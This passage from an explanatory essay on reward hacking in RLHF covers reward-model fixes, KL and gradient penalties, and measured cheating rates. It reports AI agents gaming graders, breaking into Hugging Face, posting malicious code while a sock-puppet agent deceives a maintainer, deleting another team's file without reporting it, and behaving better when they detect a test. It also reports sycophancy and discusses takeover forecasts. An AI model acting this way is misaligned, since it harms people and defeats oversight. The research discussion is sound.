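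To check that the policy wasn't just becoming more like GPT-4.1, they also compared it with Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which wasn't used in training. Its win rate against Qwen rose from 16% before training to 69% at step 300. On the harder Arena-Hard-2.0 benchmark, CARE scored only 10.7%, compared with 2.0% for fixed rubrics and 79.3% for GPT-4.

CARE can be seen as putting Greenblatt's argument into practice, with models supplying the corrections because people would be too slow. It lengthened each training step by 41%. A revised rubric takes effect the next time its prompt comes up, about 94 steps later, so 300 steps allowed only about three passes through the prompts. Whether the improvement would continue for thousands of steps is unknown. The corrections also came from models much more capable than the policy, and developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use. Li and colleagues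 say that the reference answer doesn't have to be better than the policy's, because the judge can learn from the advantages of either answer. But the reference answer must be valid and free of exploits, which is hard to guarantee for tasks that nobody can check reliably.

### A penalty on steepness instead of distance

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change which high-scoring responses the policy finds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how fast the average proxy score changes as the policy's weights change. Training maximizes

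average proxy score − γ · ‖gradient‖²

where ‖gradient‖ is the size, or norm, of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can move as far from the reference model as it likes, but it pays for being in a place where small changes to its weights would greatly change its score.

The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the score. Under certain assumptions, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces two similar responses that the reward model scores very differently. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, the reward model must have misjudged at least one response in any such pair. For example, it might give a piece of gibberish 5 points, but 0 if one character were changed.

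Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of these errors. Suppose that similar responses differ by at most 0.1 points in true score, but the reward model puts some of them more than 2 points apart. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the better response in such a pair at most 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicts a preference of over 88%. Its average prediction loss must then exceed that of a perfect reward model by at least

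2 × (0.881 − 0.525)² ≈ 0.25

times the share of such pairs among the policy's responses. Reducing that share removes this source of error without any change to the reward model.

To apply the penalty, the software computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which changes to the weights would make the score steeper, and training avoids those changes. In one set of runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a negligible increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

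The team compared penalties in two settings. In the first, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train an ordinary reward model and also judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. In the second, a small language model graded solutions to school math problems, and the table shows the policy's actual accuracy. The model sizes refer to the policies, which are all Qwen 2.5 models.

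| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Following instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

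The gains over a KL penalty were small for two of the instruction-following models and much larger in mathematics. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the grader, even though it was given the correct answers. The smaller policy did so by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as this began, so it might serve as a warning sign when nobody is measuring true quality.

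These results alone do not show that the gradient penalty allows stronger optimization. It could just be a better way of limiting optimization, and the instruction-following runs also used early stopping. An experiment on summaries gives better evidence. With a strong gradient penalty, the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's own responses fell below its starting value, meaning that the reward model scored them more accurately than the reference model's responses. The team never saw this with a KL penalty.

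### Resetting the reference model

A simpler change to training also seems to lead the policy to flatter maxima. Developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty applies only to movement since the last reset. In theory this should not change the best policy for a given overall strength of optimization. With reward r and KL weight β, each phase multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β), so k phases multiply it by exp(kr/β). A single run with a KL weight of β/k has the same optimum as those k phases.

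Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with a gold model as the judge. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the three other policies, but the last scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without. In runs that should have had the same optimum, the proxy scores were fairly similar, as the theory predicts, but the true score was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β from the start did not have this effect, and lowering it gradually during training helped less than resetting did.

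The proposed explanation is that the policy settles into a flatter region near the end of each phase. After the proxy score levels off, the gradient norm falls, and so does the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's responses. Continuing to train after the score levelled off was therefore useful, and longer phases generally worked better. If stopping early were the only protection against a faulty reward model, longer phases would be expected to do worse.

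It also differs from what Gao and colleagues saw, where changing the penalty did not change the true score at a given KL divergence. Claim (b), that more pressure on the same reward model makes results worse, has to account for the path training takes, because two policies can score similarly on the same reward model and differ considerably in quality.

The theory behind the gradient penalty has gaps, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, but text is made of separate tokens, and it needs a measure of how similar two responses are. More importantly, the theory covers only sharp errors. A reward model that overrates long answers makes a flat error, because thousands of slightly different long answers all score well. The penalty would not remove this error and could even favour it. The researchers did not see this happen, but their largest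 policy had only 3 billion parameters.

These experiments and the results on repeated labeling suggest that distance from the reference model matters mainly because reward models tend to become less accurate as the policy moves away. At more than 200 nats from the reference model, Wolf's policies had negative true scores with the first reward model and positive ones with the fourth. Fresh labels and revised rubrics improve the reward where the policy already is, while gradient penalties move the policy to where the reward is more accurate. This favours the engineering reading of RLHF, in which developers can extend the range where a reward model works.

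### Mistakes that labelers make themselves

In the debate with Greenblatt, Gleave listed three ways RLHF could fail: labelers can reward the wrong thing, the reward model can mispredict the labelers, or training can produce a capable policy with some other goal. Better reward models and better penalties mainly address misprediction. Most of the experiments testing them, like the earlier gold-model experiments, cannot detect labelers' mistakes. The mathematics problems are an exception because they have known answers.

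Labelers' mistakes can do more damage when the reward model is accurate enough for developers to optimize harder. Suppose that labelers prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly scores the falsehood 0.41 points higher. If the reference model gives the falsehood 10% of the time and the truth otherwise, the best penalized policy gives the falsehood 20% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.5 and 87% of the time when β is 0.1. New labels from the same people would not correct this.

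## What happened when reinforcement learning was scaled up

Since 2025, laboratories have put models through much more reinforcement learning than preference training involved, using verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. Labelers who prefer a confident falsehood can't distort these rewards. Many laboratories have also dropped the KL penalty. The extra training has taught some assistants to cheat, but it hasn't ruined them, which is evidence against the idea that they behave well only because developers optimize weakly.

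### Why many recipes dropped the KL penalty

A KL penalty slows training and doesn't always improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues say recent projects dropped it for these reasons on tasks where fixed rules check the answer. They cite GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the open Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking if the reward comes from a reward model or a language model judge.

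Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives newer examples. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without any reference model. Lambert's own team tested a small penalty while building TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

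Lambert's general explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The exponential formula shows why. Suppose a perfect checker gives correct answers 1 point and wrong answers 0. As β falls towards zero, the best policy gives only correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities. If the model started out solving a problem 10% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting model approaches ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and it can't increase its reward any further. With an ordinary reward model, some other response nearly always scores slightly higher, so the policy keeps changing as β falls.

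Real checkers have loopholes, though. A program can pass its tests by solving the problem, or by recognizing the test cases and returning the expected outputs. Training that rewards both equally preserves the ratio of real solutions to tricks. On an easy problem, where real solutions are far more common, the trick stays rare. On a hard problem, the model might find a real solution once in 100,000 attempts and the trick once in 1,000, and the same training then produces a model that uses the trick 99% of the time. Loopholes therefore do the most damage on hard problems, the ones developers most want their models to solve.

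A KL penalty doesn't change the ratio either. With β at 0.2, the policy would pass the tests on the hard problem only 13% of the time, but 99% of those passes would still come from the trick. Dropping the penalty removes little protection against this kind of fault, though it removes more when the score can keep rising, as it can with a reward model.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

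Lambert thinks that regularization is coming back for a different purpose as models learn to use tools. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task. To save time, training software often updates the model while some attempts are still under way, so an attempt can begin with one version of the model and end with another. The generation software also calculates slightly different probabilities from the training software. As a result, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that produced the attempt.

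According to Lambert, this mismatch now causes more trouble than distance from the starting model. In the TMax project, training became less stable once attempts ran past 10 turns, but the problem did not appear in attempts with fewer than 5 turns.

Standard PPO guards against large changes to the model by using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. This ratio can be misleading for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, the ratio is 10, but the change is only 0.009 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is a change of 10 points with a ratio of only 1.2. A newer method called DPPO estimates the size of the change directly and excludes tokens for which it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use other rules for the same purpose.

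None of these methods keeps a model near its starting point. Even if each update could raise a response's probability by at most 20%, a response that the model initially gave once in a million tries could become almost certain after 76 updates. Without a penalty, the main thing keeping the model close is reinforcement learning's tendency to find nearby solutions, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) described in *RL's Razor*.

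### How imperfect checkers teach cheating

NIST, the US government's standards institute, writes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that show how it can start. Researchers trained models in flawed environments and tracked how well the models did the intended task and how often they cheated.

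Exploits arose spontaneously in almost every case. Models that graded their own work found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it more and more. When the reward was a proxy that cheating directly increased, training rewarded cheating from the start, and cheating became the dominant strategy. Gleave had warned of the same process with reward models.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The exponential formula can't represent this spread because it treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to exploit a loophole in one training environment can affect what the model does elsewhere.

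In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports another case, from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then created a second agent that posed as a user of the product, to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. One would expect such behaviour from a model whose training rewarded success by any means, but a test of a model's behaviour can't establish which part of training was responsible.

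### Measured cheating in the newest models

More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of leading models. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

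OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The lowest rates came from two companies whose models are among the most capable, so a model can be trained heavily and still rarely cheat.

The ranking can't show what difference the KL penalty makes. Open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and Lambert names both companies as having dropped the penalty. But Grok and Gemini did worse still, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full recipes.

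A low score can also mean that a model recognizes tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

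On peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found identical rates for the two. In some cases Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made its cheating look like a grader's error. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test, and that training against visible cheating may partly teach a model when to avoid cheating.

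### The GPT-4o update

One well-known failure did involve human preferences, but it had a different cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

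Changing the mix of rewards can make a model flatter users more, even without any increase in optimization pressure. Suppose the main reward model gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while user ratings give the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 2. The reference model flatters 10% of the time, and the KL penalty coefficient β stays at 0.1. If the main reward model has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, and the best policy flatters 0.2% of the time. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the scores become 0.6 and 0.8, and the best policy flatters 45% of the time.

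The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with users, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The user trials were a poor check on the new reward signal because they measured the same kind of approval that it rewarded. Gold models have the same weakness, since they can't reveal errors that they share with the proxy. Either a tighter KL penalty or a better choice of reward would have reduced the flattery, but only the better reward would have dealt with the cause.

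### Why assistants stayed useful

Except for GPT-4o, most of these cases involve programs and task graders, not reward models trained on human preferences. They show what can happen when developers optimize hard for an imperfect score. They don't test claim (b) directly, because nobody kept the same reward model and optimized harder against it. DeepSeek, for instance, trained for a long time on rewards it trusted but only briefly on preference rewards.

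Assistants have remained useful, which is still hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the claim, that strong optimization of any kind would destroy their good behaviour. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, said in early 2026 that when he used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, it worked for a while, finished the task and waited for the next instruction. Shapira had expected that it would be hard to build agents that stop when they are done, and the experience made him slightly less pessimistic.

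One possible explanation is that preference training repairs whatever the other training damages. DeepSeek's order of training fits this, since it introduced preference rewards after the first large round of reinforcement learning on reasoning. But the Gemini models that Google DeepMind fine-tuned on demonstrations alone behaved much like the production versions in alignment tests. For that family at least, the later stages seem to have done little to damage or improve the behaviours tested.

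Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. It preserved InstructGPT's benchmark skills better than a strong KL penalty did. However, Lambert describes most such additions as scaffolding that developers use to stabilize one setup and remove in the next generation of models. Mixing in pretraining text is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation today, though training on a wide variety of tasks may have a similar effect.

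The remaining possible explanation is that the trained model stays close to the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards barely changes the probabilities of most tokens but changes a few by a lot, so a trained model still writes mostly what it would have written before. This could explain why its language and manners survive. It gives less reason to expect that its goals stay the same, because a few tokens can determine the plan that the rest of the output follows.

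### How much depends on staying close

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on the Alignment Forum, begins with a thought experiment about a device that makes a wish come true by the most likely route. Its owner wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. The post suggests that failures of this type were common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models, and asks whether modern training methods explain the difference.

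Those methods move probability from worse actions to better ones while limiting the size of each update. The author argues that if a model has learned that carrying someone out through the front door is good, it generally won't blow up the building unless similar strategies have worked for it before. Research that developers do anyway to make training stable would then also benefit safety. The author adds that some risk remains, and that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

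This argument is reasonable for strategies that a model never tries. But training samples an enormous number of attempts, and the IBM experiments show that models can find an exploit by chance and build on it. Limiting each update slows this process but doesn't stop it.

A different objection, made in a reply to the question, is that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, where it prevents gibberish, and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model can write "long beautiful paragraphs" whose natural conclusion is to cheat. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model initially decides to cheat once in 1,000 attempts, and training makes it cheat every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then 6.9 nats. Over a transcript of 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.0007 nats per token, which is too small to notice in the prose.

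### Imitation with a thin layer on top

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the reason is that it is imitating what people would do in similar circumstances. He attributes the other 1% to post-training.

Byrnes illustrates this with a difficult proof, using partly made-up numbers. A network with random weights would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, preference training to 1%, and training on verifiable rewards to 30%. The total improvement is 49.5 factors of ten, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95%, which is less than 99% but still nearly all of the improvement.

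The comparison reverses when measured by usefulness, because verifiable rewards account for 29 of the 30 percentage points. Even that gain doesn't require the model to move far. Raising the success rate from 1% to 30% takes a move of at least 0.78 nats, and a developer with a reliable checker could get the same rate by drawing 36 attempts from the earlier model and keeping one that passes. So the amount of computing power used in training is a poor guide to how far a model has moved, since a lot of training can produce a fairly small change.

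Byrnes's explanation of why assistants seem nice also starts with imitation. In human writing, people who behave nicely usually keep doing so when circumstances change, and a pretrained model picks up the same pattern. A small part of the model's nice behaviour would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and some of its other behaviour is incoherent or bad-tempered. Preference training removes most of the bad-tempered behaviour, but raters can't tell lasting niceness from the opportunistic kind, so Byrnes expects the ratio between the two to stay the same. This is consistent with the exponential formula, in which responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

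Training on verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour opportunism. As evidence, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Byrnes describes the effect as an exchange rate at which developers trade some of a model's good character for competence. Fixing faulty training environments should reduce the loss of character, but Byrnes doesn't know whether it can reach zero. The newest models cheat at low rates, which suggests that developers can reduce the loss considerably, unless the models are mainly getting better at recognizing tests.

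In 2026 Byrnes discussed the same idea with Shapira. The episode's outline says post-training and verifiable rewards add a "thin layer" of consequentialism, or choosing actions for their results. On this view, current assistants are fairly safe because the layer is thin, which is close to claim (c), that most of the good behaviour comes from the reference model. Byrnes gave a 90% probability of catastrophe, but mainly because of a future kind of AI that would learn from rewards without imitating people. For language models, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that if training on verifiable rewards grows enough to outweigh imitation, people should become correspondingly more concerned about deception.

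Many researchers who work on language models are more hopeful. Byrnes summarizes their position as trusting that the assistants are as nice as they seem, since in most people's experience nice behaviour isn't a cover for a scheme. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence about current models but doubts that it carries over to future ones. The disagreement is mainly about whether more training will change the source of the assistants' behaviour.

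### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and warned of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. He meant that the systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

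Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid rather than a cure, because training gives models an incentive to score highly, which isn't the same as teaching them to help people. This is the gap between proxy score and true score. They think it becomes more dangerous as models get better at exploiting it. Hinton compared supervising such systems to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

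Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will work for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution while they are improving one another.

These forecasts are one expert's judgement, and experiments on today's models can't confirm them. For the next few generations of models, they are compatible with the engineering reading of RLHF, in which developers keep extending the range where a reward works. Christiano and Hinton disagree with that reading about what happens once models do work that people can't judge, because people would then have no reliable way to find and correct a grader's mistakes.
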